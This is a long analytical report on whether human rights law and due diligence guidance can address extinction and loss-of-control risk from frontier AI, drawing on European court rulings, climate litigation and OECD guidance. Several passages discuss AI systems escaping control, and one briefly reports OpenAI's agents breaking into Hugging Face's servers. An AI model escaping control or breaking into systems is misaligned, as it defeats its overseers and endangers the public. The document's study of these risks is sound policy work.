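An individual's risk of dying in the smallest disaster is a million times lower than the chance of the disaster itself, but for extinction the two are equal. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction gives every living person a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of death, or about 1% over ten years and almost 5% over fifty. In a rich country, a ten-year-old's yearly chance of dying from all other causes is roughly 1 in 10,000, so the extinction risk would be about ten times larger than the rest combined. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits for when a lethal risk deserves concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The extinction risk would be a hundred times the higher limit.

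This also answers the doubt about rights-holders. For many pollutants, epidemiologists can show that some extra people will get cancer but never which ones. Hansson observes that one may then say there are no identifiable rights-holders, and hence no rights, which might explain why societies spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on prevention. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so the rights-holders are identifiable, and each can point to a substantial risk to themselves.

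All the main theories can therefore account for the danger, but they differ on how much weight to give it. McCarthy adds claims together, so the small claims of 8 billion people make an enormous one. Contractualists do not add claims, so whether they judge complaints beforehand (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*), they cannot say that an extinction risk to 8 billion people is worse than an equal risk to one neighbour. A food additive that gives each person an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of death would give everyone the same *ex ante* complaint as the extinction risk. But about 8 million people are certain to die from the additive, and *ex post* each has the complaint of someone who was killed. With the extinction risk, the chance that anybody dies is no higher than the chance that any given person dies, so nobody is certain to die. An *ex post* contractualist who discounts complaints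 by the chance that somebody dies would therefore find the additive much worse, though the expected number of deaths is the same.

That is a serious gap in judging how bad extinction would be. It matters less in judging whether a developer may run the risk, because a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of death is already a strong objection, and few people could point to a benefit from one company's model large enough to outweigh that objection.

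Future cures could perhaps offset the risk for some people. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying in a given year, and medical advances that cut this by a fiftieth would cancel the added danger. The ten-year-old has almost nothing to gain in the same year, although she might gain a good deal in old age. A developer that appeals to future cures therefore has a better answer for some people than for others. Under Hansson's rule, it would have to show that the bargain is fair to the child as well. It would also have to show that the cures depend on running the risk.

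The usual case for relying on expected deaths is weaker here too. Seat-belt rules save a predictable number of lives because accidents are frequent and good and bad luck cancel out over a year. Hansson points out that this averaging cannot work for extreme events such as nuclear war. At a risk of 0.1% a year, there is a 99% chance that a decade passes without a death, so the public could learn very little from a clean safety record over that time.

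Compensation does not work for catastrophic risks as it does for smaller ones. McCarthy argues that someone who imposes a risk can usually satisfy the right by guaranteeing to pay anyone who is harmed. This is much cheaper than paying everyone exposed, and it doesn't require knowing the probability of harm, which would be useful for AI. Death is already a problem for this approach, because the victim can't be paid. Nozick suggested that a person could benefit while alive by selling the right to any payment due on his death. But nobody would buy that right if the catastrophe that triggered the payment would also eliminate the buyer, the debtor and the courts.

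The remaining options are paying everyone in advance or not running the risk. Even at $1 million per life, far below the value that US regulators use, compensating 8 billion people for a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of death would cost $8 trillion a year.

A developer could ask for consent instead, but it cannot ask 8 billion people one by one. McCarthy thinks the duty to seek consent lapses when seeking it would be unduly onerous. Perversely, this would make the duty easier for a frontier developer to escape as it endangers more people. Requiring unanimous consent is no better because, as Hansson notes, anyone could then stop everyone else from driving. Some public body would have to decide on people's behalf, which again raises Nozick's problem of who is entitled to make that decision, this time for the whole world.

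### People who are not yet born

The reasoning so far has covered only living people. The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes it hard to extend that reasoning to later generations. In one of his cases, a country adopts an energy policy that involves burying nuclear waste, and centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. But a policy on that scale affects who meets whom and when they have children, so none of the victims would have existed if the country had chosen the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them than the alternative.

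Some people whom AI harms in the future may exist only because AI was developed. This is awkward for McCarthy, who measures the burden of a risk by how much worse off it makes the person who bears it. The difficulty is smaller if a right is a limit on how others may treat a person. A mother who kills her child cannot defend herself by saying that the child would not have existed without her. Similarly, a developer whose system kills a teenager in 2045 cannot defend itself by showing that her parents met because of the upheaval AI caused. She will have a right to life by then, and the developer can foresee that someone like her will exist.

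Extinction raises a further problem, because the people of later centuries would never exist. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring suffering or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two, which concern people who exist and can object.

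In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) disagree with her and with Frick, who also denies that preventing future lives is part of what would make causing extinction wrong. They draw on Parfit's later suggestion that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. Even if existence can benefit a person in this way, it doesn't follow that anyone has a right to it. There is no time at which anyone could violate a right of someone who never exists, and a general right to be born would give every couple a duty to have children.

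Parfit himself thought a great deal was at stake beyond the lives of people alive today. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because civilisation could recover from the smaller war and continue for a very long time. But for a person alive today, the two wars carry almost the same risk. If each has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year, that person has a 0.099% chance of dying in the smaller war and a 0.1% chance of dying in the larger one. If we consider only the rights of the living, the last 1% of deaths counts much like any other 1%.

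In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that philosophers agree less on why human extinction would be a tragedy than on whether it would be one. The best-known argument is utilitarian and adds up the happiness of everyone who would have lived. Owen Clifton raises two objections in a paper abstract published by Queen's University. Many people think there is reason to make existing people happier, but not to create more happy people. Also, a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, though few people would mourn its loss as much.

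How much the two approaches differ in practice depends on the probability of extinction. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would live. A yearly extinction risk of one in 10 million would then mean an expected loss of 10 million future lives, but only 800 lives among people now alive. Each living person would face a risk one-tenth the size of the lower of the limits Hansson reports. Someone who counts the whole future would want the developer to keep spending heavily to reduce that risk, while people now alive could reasonably accept it in return for fairly modest benefits.

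If the risk is one in 1,000 a year, the claims of people alive today are enough to support nearly everything a human rights advocate would ask of a frontier developer. These people can demand that the developer look for the danger, reduce it, submit to outside judgement and stop if it cannot reduce the risk. The claims of living people are also enough when loss of control kills nobody. People who lost any say in how they are governed would have a complaint immediately, and each generation born under the same conditions would have its own complaint.

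Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, show how such a position might work in practice. They want advanced AI systems to rule out any plan that would violate a negative right, which is a right against harmful interference, such as the right to life. They choose these rights because most of the world already accepts them. For the same reason, they leave open whether to include the rights of future people, which could be added if a consensus develops. In the Maastricht Principles, a 2023 statement, legal experts already claim human rights for future generations. If a company considers only the rights of living people, it has little reason to prefer a disaster with survivors to one without, and no reason to spend more on preventing extinction once the risk to each living person is negligible.

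## Has human rights law dealt with uncertain threats to whole populations?

Courts and UN bodies often have to decide when a danger that may never kill anyone is serious enough to oblige a government to act. Since the 1990s they have moved from cases about one attacker and one threatened family to cases about pollution and climate change, which can affect millions of people. Almost all of these decisions concern states, but they matter for companies because the Guiding Principles ask companies to respect the same rights. A court's view of what threatens the right to life therefore helps define which risks a company should look for.

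### From a threatened family to a polluted region

The strictest test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988 a London teacher obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had missed a series of warnings. The Court held that a state violates the right to life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, that an identified person's life was at "real and immediate risk" from someone else's crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The British government argued that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count, but the Court rejected that standard as too rigid.

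The family still lost, because the Court found no point at which the police should have realised that the Osmans' lives were in danger. The police knew about the teacher's attachment to the boy and about vandalism at the family's home, but they had no evidence that the teacher was responsible for the vandalism, and a psychiatrist who examined him three times had found no mental illness.

The Osman test is strict for practical reasons. As Police Human Rights Resources' *Van Colle v. The United Kingdom* records, the duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, who have limited resources and cannot predict what people will do. Warnings that a future AI system might kill everyone would probably fail the test, mainly because nobody can show that the danger is immediate. Identifying who is at risk is less of an obstacle, since such a system would endanger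 every living person.

Courts expect more of a state when the danger comes from an activity that it can license and inspect in advance. In 1993 a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul buried the shacks below. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier. *Asserting the Right to Life in Industry* (2007) reports 39 deaths, including nine close relatives of the man who brought the case. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life without requiring the man to show that officials knew which households would die. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court held that the duty to protect life covers any activity, public or private, and applies especially to dangerous industries.

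The Court took the same approach to natural hazards in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), after mudslides struck a town in the Caucasus where the authorities had not repaired a damaged protective dam. In *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012), people who had survived a reservoir flood won their case because their lives had clearly been at risk. European law therefore accepts roughly what Nozick and Thomson found so hard to justify, that a state can violate someone's right to life without killing them, although the flood in *Kolyadenko* had actually happened.

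The European Court of Human Rights went furthest in addressing uncertain threats to whole populations in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups and ordinary businesses dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste around Naples and Caserta, in an area known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. About 2.9 million people live in the 90 municipalities that Italy lists as affected. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary inquiry reported rising cancer deaths in 1996, but the state had no systematic approach to mapping the contamination until a decree in 2013. By then the US Navy had issued precautions to its own staff in the area.

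Italy argued that nobody had proved that the waste caused any particular applicant's illness. The Court did not require such proof. It found that the residents faced a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and that the risk was imminent because they had lived for years amid pollution they could not avoid. Italy had a duty to protect them despite scientific uncertainty about the effects on a given person, because a central part of that duty was to investigate the risk. Otherwise a government could escape its obligation by failing to investigate.

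Italy should therefore have assessed the contamination, studied its effects on health, fought the dumping and told residents what they were exposed to. The Court gave Italy two years from when the judgment became final to produce a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform. According to ECHR Blog (2025), this was the first time the Court had found that large-scale pollution violated the right to life. Heri (2025) describes the Court's approach to causation as risk-based.

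The passage about failing to find out is the most useful for AI in these judgments, but it dealt with a fairly narrow uncertainty. Italy accepted that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous, so the only open question was what they had done to particular people. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is a real danger at all.

The European Court of Human Rights was also cautious about who could complain. It turned away applicants who lived outside the 90 listed municipalities, even though some of their towns were surrounded by listed ones, because it lacked evidence that the pollution had reached them. Environmental associations could not sue on their members' behalf either. The Court had relaxed its demand for proof of causation, but it still used the official list to limit the number of claimants, which it could not do for a threat to the whole world.

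An older case more closely resembles AI risk, and the claimants lost it. In the 1990s, people living near a Swiss nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its operating licence. The European Court found in 1997 that the renewal had not put them in specific, grave and imminent danger (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The dispute was about access to a court, not directly about the right to life, and the Court has become more receptive since. Still, the case involved a small chance of a vast technological accident that had not happened, which is much closer to a frontier developer's situation than a region full of buried waste.

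### Weapons of mass destruction and future generations

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a broader view than the European Court. Its interpretations do not bind states, though courts and lawyers often rely on them. In its *General comment No. 36* (2018), the Committee wrote that states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. It did not require the threat to be immediate.

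The duty covers threats from private companies. It also covers company activities at home that have a direct and foreseeable effect on lives abroad, which would matter for a frontier developer whose model people use everywhere. But the Committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on the state.

The Committee had already dealt with one threat of mass death, weapons of mass destruction. It considers their threat or use incompatible with respect for the right to life, because they can destroy life "on a catastrophic scale". States must take all necessary measures to stop these weapons from spreading, including to non-state groups, and must guard against their accidental use. These duties apply even when no particular victim can be identified. The passage bears most directly on misuse of AI. If a model could give terrorists practical help in making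 a pathogen, a government that knew this and did nothing would find it hard to claim that it had taken all necessary measures. The passage gives less support to a duty concerning loss of control, because that danger is disputed in a way that the destructive power of nuclear weapons is not.

The Committee went further on autonomous weapons and reversed the burden of proof. It said states should not develop or use weapons that lack human judgement unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life. A similar rule for frontier models would require developers to demonstrate safety before building them. But the Committee was writing about weapons, and a general-purpose model is not a weapon merely because someone could use it as one.

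In a paragraph on the environment, the UN Human Rights Committee counted climate change, environmental damage and unsustainable development among the gravest dangers to the right to life of "present and future generations". It also asked states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach in environmental matters. A Committee drafting record shows that one member proposed replacing "take due note of" with the stronger "have due regard for", but even that wording is mild.

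The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations go much further, though they are not binding. They require states to respect the rights of future people now, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity. They define future generations as those that do not yet exist but will. This definition covers people who will be born into a world that AI has damaged, but not people whom extinction would prevent from being born.

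### Who can complain about climate change?

Climate change is the closest test so far of whether human rights law can deal with a harm that threatens almost everyone. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*. Four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members had brought the case, arguing that heatwaves endangered older women in particular and that Switzerland was doing too little about its emissions.

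The Court refused to treat the four women as victims. To qualify, an individual must show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. The Court set this threshold very high because otherwise nearly anybody could sue. But it allowed the association to bring the case for its members, and it found that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life by failing to adopt adequate climate rules. It did not decide whether the right to life also applied.

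Extinction would be a graver harm than a heatwave, but it threatens everyone, so if one person could sue over it, anyone could. The European Court of Human Rights wanted to avoid that situation. An association would therefore be the natural claimant against a government that neglected AI risk. It could not simply rely on the Swiss case, though, because in the Italian waste case the Court limited the new rule on associations to climate change.

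The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. It held that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A government may breach its obligations by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. The care required of a state depends on both the probability and the severity of the possible harm, so in principle a small chance of enormous harm could call for strict precautions.

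The judges also said that a state can breach the duty before anyone traces a particular loss to its emissions, but that a claimant who wants reparation must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. This distinction would help anyone seeking to make a government act on AI before a disaster. However, the opinion is not binding. The Court could also rely on decades of scientific assessments that governments had endorsed, whereas there is no comparable agreement about loss of control.

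### Oil companies and the Guiding Principles

In 2015, typhoon survivors and Greenpeace asked the Philippine Commission on Human Rights to investigate 47 large producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. In its 2022 report, the Commission applied the Guiding Principles to climate change. It found that the companies had known for decades that their products were changing the climate, and that some had deliberately spread doubt about the science. It said such conduct could be grounds for legal liability. However, the Commission had no power to award damages, and many of the companies disputed its authority.

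Deception is easier to prove than a company's share of the damage from a storm. Similarly, an investigator who cannot estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction may still be able to prove that a developer hid alarming test results.

Dutch civil law includes an open-ended duty of care towards other people, which judges can enforce with binding orders. In 2021 a district court in The Hague used the Guiding Principles, which are not binding on their own, and the rights to life and private life to work out what that duty required of Shell. It ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030 (Alliance News, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026). The order also covered emissions from suppliers and customers, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those.

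An appeals court overturned the order in 2024. According to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026), the judges agreed that Shell was obliged to reduce its emissions but could not determine a precise percentage. Scientists can estimate how much the world has to cut, but they do not agree on one oil company's share. The judges also doubted that ordering Shell to sell less fuel would help, since other suppliers could supply its customers instead.

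Milieudefensie (2026), the environmental group that sued, says that Shell already has a duty to cut its emissions, while Shell (2026) stresses that the court dismissed every claim. Both are right, which shows that a duty may achieve little if nobody can say what would fulfil it.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026 but has not yet ruled. Clark (2026) writes in *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions* that the case is billed as the first in which a country's highest court will consider a company's responsibility to curb emissions. The judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

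On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce when they burn its oil and gas, according to *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026). Since 2017, French law has required large companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious harm to people and the environment, so French judges do not need to derive such a duty from general principles. In the United States, the Supreme Court is still considering whether communities in Colorado may sue ExxonMobil and Suncor for climate damage under state law, in a case that began in 2018, according to *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026).

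### Where the comparison with AI fails

All of these climate cases rely on measurements. Scientists have tracked carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958. They can also observe the warming and estimate how much more likely it has made a particular heatwave. The researcher Richard Heede traced 63% of the industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. A claimant can therefore tell a court roughly what Shell has emitted and what happens as emissions rise.

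There is no unit for measuring a developer's share of the risk of extinction from AI. Evaluators can show that a model finds software flaws or breaks out of a test environment, but they have no accepted way to convert such results into a probability that people will die. Climate damage, by contrast, builds up gradually, so a court can look at harm that has already occurred and order a company to reduce its contribution. An AI catastrophe might happen without any smaller harm beforehand for a court to examine.

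Some differences between AI and climate change count against the AI developer. Shell can truthfully say that it is one of many contributors to climate change and that no single barrel of oil causes a flood. But a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, and if humanity survived, investigators might trace it to one company more easily than they can trace a typhoon to one oil company.

The argument that a rival would supply the same product anyway, which Shell can make about petrol, is also weaker for frontier AI developers. If a developer is ahead of its competitors, holding back a dangerous model at least delays the release of such a model. And a developer cannot excuse a failure to contain its own system by pointing to a careless rival.

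A judge would have even more trouble setting a numerical limit for AI risk than the Dutch judges had setting a percentage for Shell. A court could more easily order procedures. It could require a developer to test a model before release, report serious incidents or show that it can shut a system down, without first deciding what probability of disaster is acceptable.

### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

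Druzin and colleagues, three legal scholars, argue that states already have an obligation to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They combine environmental law with the right to life, in five steps:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could end humanity, but nobody can rule it out. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, more than a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
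2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. The three scholars consider this a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials. The threat does not have to be human, as the Russian mudslide case established, and the victims may live in another country.
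4. The threat does not have to be certain or imminent. For this they rely on the Human Rights Committee's general comment, a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on the environment, and the European cases about dangerous activities.
5. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and pass laws to control it. The European Court has said that such laws should cover the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and should make those who run it take practical steps to protect the public.

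The first and third steps are sound, but the second is disputable, as the scholars acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general international law, and some lawyers think it applies only to the environment.

Most of the argument depends on the fourth step, which is also the weakest. Druzin and colleagues support it partly with *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas, because the Human Rights Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to protect the islands. It did find that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their culture and to private and family life. The case is therefore good evidence that people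 can complain about a distant threat to life, but it does little to show that such a threat obliges a state to act at once.

The other authorities have limits too. The Inter-American Court and the Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution against environmental damage. The European cases concerned hazards that everyone recognised, such as methane, mud and toxic waste. Even in the Italian case, the European Court looked for a "real and imminent" risk, though it interpreted those words generously.

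The argument is more convincing if it is limited to a duty to investigate. The European Court of Human Rights considered that the first studies of cancer around Naples raised credible concerns that called for urgent research, even though they did not prove that waste was the cause. The warnings from AI researchers look similar, and governments now also have a real escape to consider, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. That incident did not put anyone's life at risk, so it does not establish the kind of danger that the Court found in Italy, but it makes it harder for a government to say it had no reason to investigate.

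On this reading, states that host frontier developers must find out what the most capable models can do, which probably means independent testing and compulsory reports of serious incidents. If they discover a grave danger, they must act on it. The European Court gives governments wide latitude in choosing how to protect people, so states would not have to impose the halt in development that the signatories of the moratorium statement want. A state could reasonably choose licensing instead.

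The right to life is hard to enforce against the United States or China. The European Convention on Human Rights binds neither country. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but holds that its courts cannot apply it directly, and China has signed it without ratifying it. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also customary international law, which applies regardless of treaties, but that does not give anyone a court in which to sue.

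### From a state's duty to a company's

Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law does not currently place a legal requirement on private AI developers to take precautions against extinction, though they think this may change. Türk would like the law to change. He supports the negotiations on a binding treaty on business and human rights, UN News reports, and he has pointed to courts in Brazil, Britain, Colombia, Thailand and the United States that found companies could be accountable for abuses.

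For now, legislation is the most direct way to turn a state's duty into a company's. In its general comment, the Human Rights Committee asks states to ensure that corporate activities are consistent with the right to life, taking account of international standards of corporate responsibility. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The joint committee complained that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That principle suits catastrophic risk well, since a customer can do little about a model's hidden tendencies. But the joint committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and remedies, so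 a law that followed its priorities might leave out loss of control.

The other way is for judges to use human rights to interpret an ordinary duty of care, as the Dutch courts did. This needs no new statute, but it is slow. The Shell litigation has gone on for more than seven years without producing a lasting order.

However a company acquires the duty, it should not be a copy of the state's. Ruggie rejected that approach because companies are not democratic institutions, and the European cases show why his objection matters in practice. Judges give governments latitude because governments have to divide limited resources among many public needs. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety is not balancing hospitals against flood defences, so it has a much weaker claim to the same latitude.

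The duty to investigate, however, applies to a developer at least as strongly as to a state. Italy had to search for waste that criminals had hidden on private land, whereas a developer built its own model, can test it before anyone else and holds most of the evidence. The Guiding Principles already require companies to assess potential harm, and under the reasoning in the Italian case, a developer could not skip that assessment on the grounds that nobody has proved the danger. It would also have to share what it learned, as the Italian authorities should have done with the people living near the waste.

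In the European cases, public authorities are responsible for deciding whether the public should accept the remaining risk, and they have to answer for that decision in court. A developer can refuse to release a model it considers too dangerous, but the state still has a duty to check a model that the developer judges safe enough.

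## How does due diligence rank a small chance of a vast harm?

A developer may find more dangers than it can deal with at once. One model may already be rejecting qualified loan applicants, while another might someday escape the developer's control or might never hurt anyone. Under Principle 24, the company should start with the most severe harm. Severity depends on a harm's scale, scope and irremediable character, not its probability.

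### Why severity comes first

Human rights law has no hierarchy of rights, so a company cannot decide that privacy matters more than free speech and ignore free speech. But if it lacks the staff, money or access to address every harm at once, the United Nations guide to the Guiding Principles lets it start with the most severe. It then moves on to the next most severe, until it has addressed them all.

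The guide acknowledges that standard risk management gives probability a primary role when a harm has not happened yet, but it says that a low probability "alone cannot justify reducing the priority of efforts to mitigate the risk". A company that wants to postpone work on a severe risk must consider whether the harm could be repaired later. Delay can also make repair harder. For example, workers who lose their jobs unfairly may move away to find other work, which makes it harder for their old employer to reinstate them.

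The guide is not quite consistent about this. Under its definitions, probability can affect the order in which companies address harms "in some circumstances", but a checklist near the end includes the question of whether companies prioritize severe potential harms "regardless of" probability. The passages are compatible if probability only decides between harms of similar severity. A company that fears a fatal accident at either of two factories would start with the more likely accident and address both before any milder problem.

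There are good arguments for such a rule. The company usually estimates the probability itself and often profits from a low figure. If it underestimates a reparable harm, it can make amends afterwards, but it cannot make amends to someone it has killed. If it ranked risks by multiplying severity by probability, enough mild and likely harms could outweigh a threat to somebody's life. A system of individual rights is supposed to prevent that. But none of these arguments justifies giving a one-in-a-billion chance the same attention as a one-in-a-hundred chance.

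### Three risks in order

Suppose a frontier developer faces three risks, with invented figures:

- **Bias.** Its model will almost certainly give biased credit scores to ten million people this year. The company can find these people and have their applications reopened.
- **Attack.** Each year there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 1,000 people.
- **Extinction.** Each year there is a 0.1% chance that a system will escape control and kill all eight billion people alive.

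Extinction is the most severe by every measure, since it would kill everyone and leave nobody to restore. The other two are harder to rank because the bias reaches 10,000 times as many people as the attack, and the Guiding Principles have no formula for combining scope with scale. But losing a loan is less grave than dying, and the company can reverse it, so the attack should come second. If the model were misreading cancer symptoms instead of credit histories, the bias would also kill people and might rank higher.

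Ranking the harms by expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, gives the same order. Extinction accounts for 8 million expected deaths a year, the attack for 10 deaths and the bias for none. A developer that believes these figures doesn't need to choose between the two methods.

Now suppose that new evidence lowers the estimated yearly chance of extinction to one in a billion. Expected deaths from extinction fall to eight a year, two fewer than from the attack, but extinction would be just as severe as before.

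| Risk | Rank by severity | Expected deaths a year if extinction has a 0.1% chance | Expected deaths a year if extinction has a one-in-a-billion chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1st | 8 million (1st) | 8 (2nd) |
| Attack | 2nd | 10 (2nd) | 10 (1st) |
| Bias | 3rd | 0 (3rd) | 0 (3rd) |

The two methods disagree once the chance of extinction drops below 1.25 in a billion a year. Below that, if the attack could strike anyone, each living person is more likely to die in the attack than from extinction. At one in a billion a year, extinction has a one in 10 million chance of happening over a century, while the attack has about a 63% chance of happening at least once. A developer that still put extinction first would have trouble justifying that choice to the families of the attack's victims. Ranking by severity would put extinction first even at one in a trillion. Taken literally, the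 rule would put extinction at the top of a company's list whenever someone could describe a conceivable way for it to happen.

Ranking harms by expected deaths also has drawbacks. The bias scores zero, although it harms ten million people. The ranking counts only people alive today, and including the 100 trillion who might live later would put extinction first again, even if its probability were one in a billion.

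Neither method accounts for how much harm a company can prevent. If a year's work could either prevent the attack or reduce the one-in-a-billion risk of extinction by a tenth, preventing the attack would save ten expected lives among people now living, while reducing the extinction risk would save less than one.

Human rights due diligence therefore covers extreme risk without any amendment to the Guiding Principles. A developer cannot set aside a threat to everyone's life just because it is unlikely. To keep out far-fetched scenarios, the company could limit its list to reasonably foreseeable dangers, a test that the UN Human Rights Committee also uses for threats to life. This test would include a danger that many AI researchers take seriously and exclude an invented one, but it would not settle how probable a danger has to be.

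But a ranking doesn't show which risks are acceptable. Extinction ranks first whether its probability is 0.1% or one in a billion, though many people who would never accept the higher figure might accept the lower one. The ranking also doesn't show when a company has done enough about one risk and can turn to the next. According to the United Nations guide, a company should prevent a potential harm or at least reduce it "as far as possible". A developer could always run one more test for loss of control, so if it followed the ranking strictly, it might never get to the rejected loan applicants. A large company can avoid this by working on several risks at once, but it still would not know whether the remaining danger was low enough to release the model.

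Principle 23 comes closest to an absolute limit. It asks companies to treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance, even where no law clearly applies. The guide's examples of gross abuses include genocide, slavery and torture, which people generally commit on purpose. The principle would probably cover a developer that knowingly helped a group commit mass murder, but it applies less clearly to an accident with an escaped AI system, however many people the accident killed.

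### How practitioners bring likelihood back

Assessors often include likelihood anyway. NomoGaia's *Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), a method for assessing a company's operations at a particular site, uses a matrix of likelihood and extent to find the risks that need the most immediate attention. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) reports that the consultancy BSR also counts likelihood, and follows BSR in adding it to the UN's measures of severity.

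A mining company may have dozens of possible fatal accidents on its list, and it cannot decide which tunnel to inspect first by severity alone. A matrix that ranks risks by both severity and likelihood works well when past accidents give a rough idea of the odds. It is less useful for extinction, because a matrix with only a few levels could put a 0.1% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance in the same "low" box.

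Under the OECD's voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the significance of a harm depends on both its likelihood and its severity. The guidance is for companies that supply, develop or use AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released it at the India AI Impact Summit, as AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) reports. The OECD describes its standards as aligned with the Guiding Principles, but this guidance gives likelihood a larger role than the United Nations guide does.

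The OECD discusses a system that poses one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but milder risk. It says the developer should show that it is monitoring both and has a process for responding to the one it "considers most significant at that time". The developer should also consult the people affected and explain its priorities publicly. But it could still follow this guidance whether it put bias or extinction first.

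The OECD illustrates likelihood with numerous reports of people misusing similar systems, or a chatbot that shares violent content with 20% of its users. Both are evidence from past events. A company would find no such evidence for an unprecedented harm, and it could easily mistake that absence for a low probability. The OECD's examples of severe harms include prison sentencing, sexual blackmail, cancelled welfare payments and a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but not mass death.

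The chapters that set out the OECD's process cover some aspects of catastrophic harm and loss of control, though they mention neither by name. The OECD's list of high-risk uses begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the possibility that AI makes weapons easier to develop. The OECD advises developers to secure their models' weights and to have ways of deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Developers who are not confident that they can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one. The OECD says developers should stop development and deployment where serious harm is imminent or already occurring, until they can manage the risk sufficiently, but a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of extinction might never count as imminent.

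The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says this will keep the guidance from going out of date. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) wanted more specific guidance, as it explained in *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. OECD Watch likewise regrets, in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, that the final text fails to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. Both groups were mainly worried about harms AI is already causing, but the risk-agnostic approach also means a frontier developer can follow the guidance without asking whether its model could escape control.

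### Can a company tolerate a risk to human rights?

The OECD advises companies to set "risk-tolerance thresholds" to help them rate severity and likelihood as low, medium or high and decide when to investigate further. It proposes no figures, so each company sets its own thresholds. A company that only uses AI may not need to do further in-depth work on a low risk.

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) rejects the idea of risk tolerance, by which it means that a company may accept a certain amount of risk and do little or nothing about it. Like the Guiding Principles, it also rules out offsetting harm against benefits. The OECD, by contrast, suggests that companies consider an AI system's benefits when they choose how to reduce its risks.

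BSR is right that a company should not be free to decide that its product's benefits excuse the deaths it causes. But BSR also concedes that no company can remove every risk. A developer that releases a model has accepted the remaining danger, even if it never uses the word "tolerance". Refusing to name a figure doesn't reduce that danger, and it makes the decision harder for outsiders to challenge. NomoGaia is more open about the limits of its method, acknowledging that its assessors are unlikely to require a client to report, or immediately remedy, slight and temporary effects on a few people.

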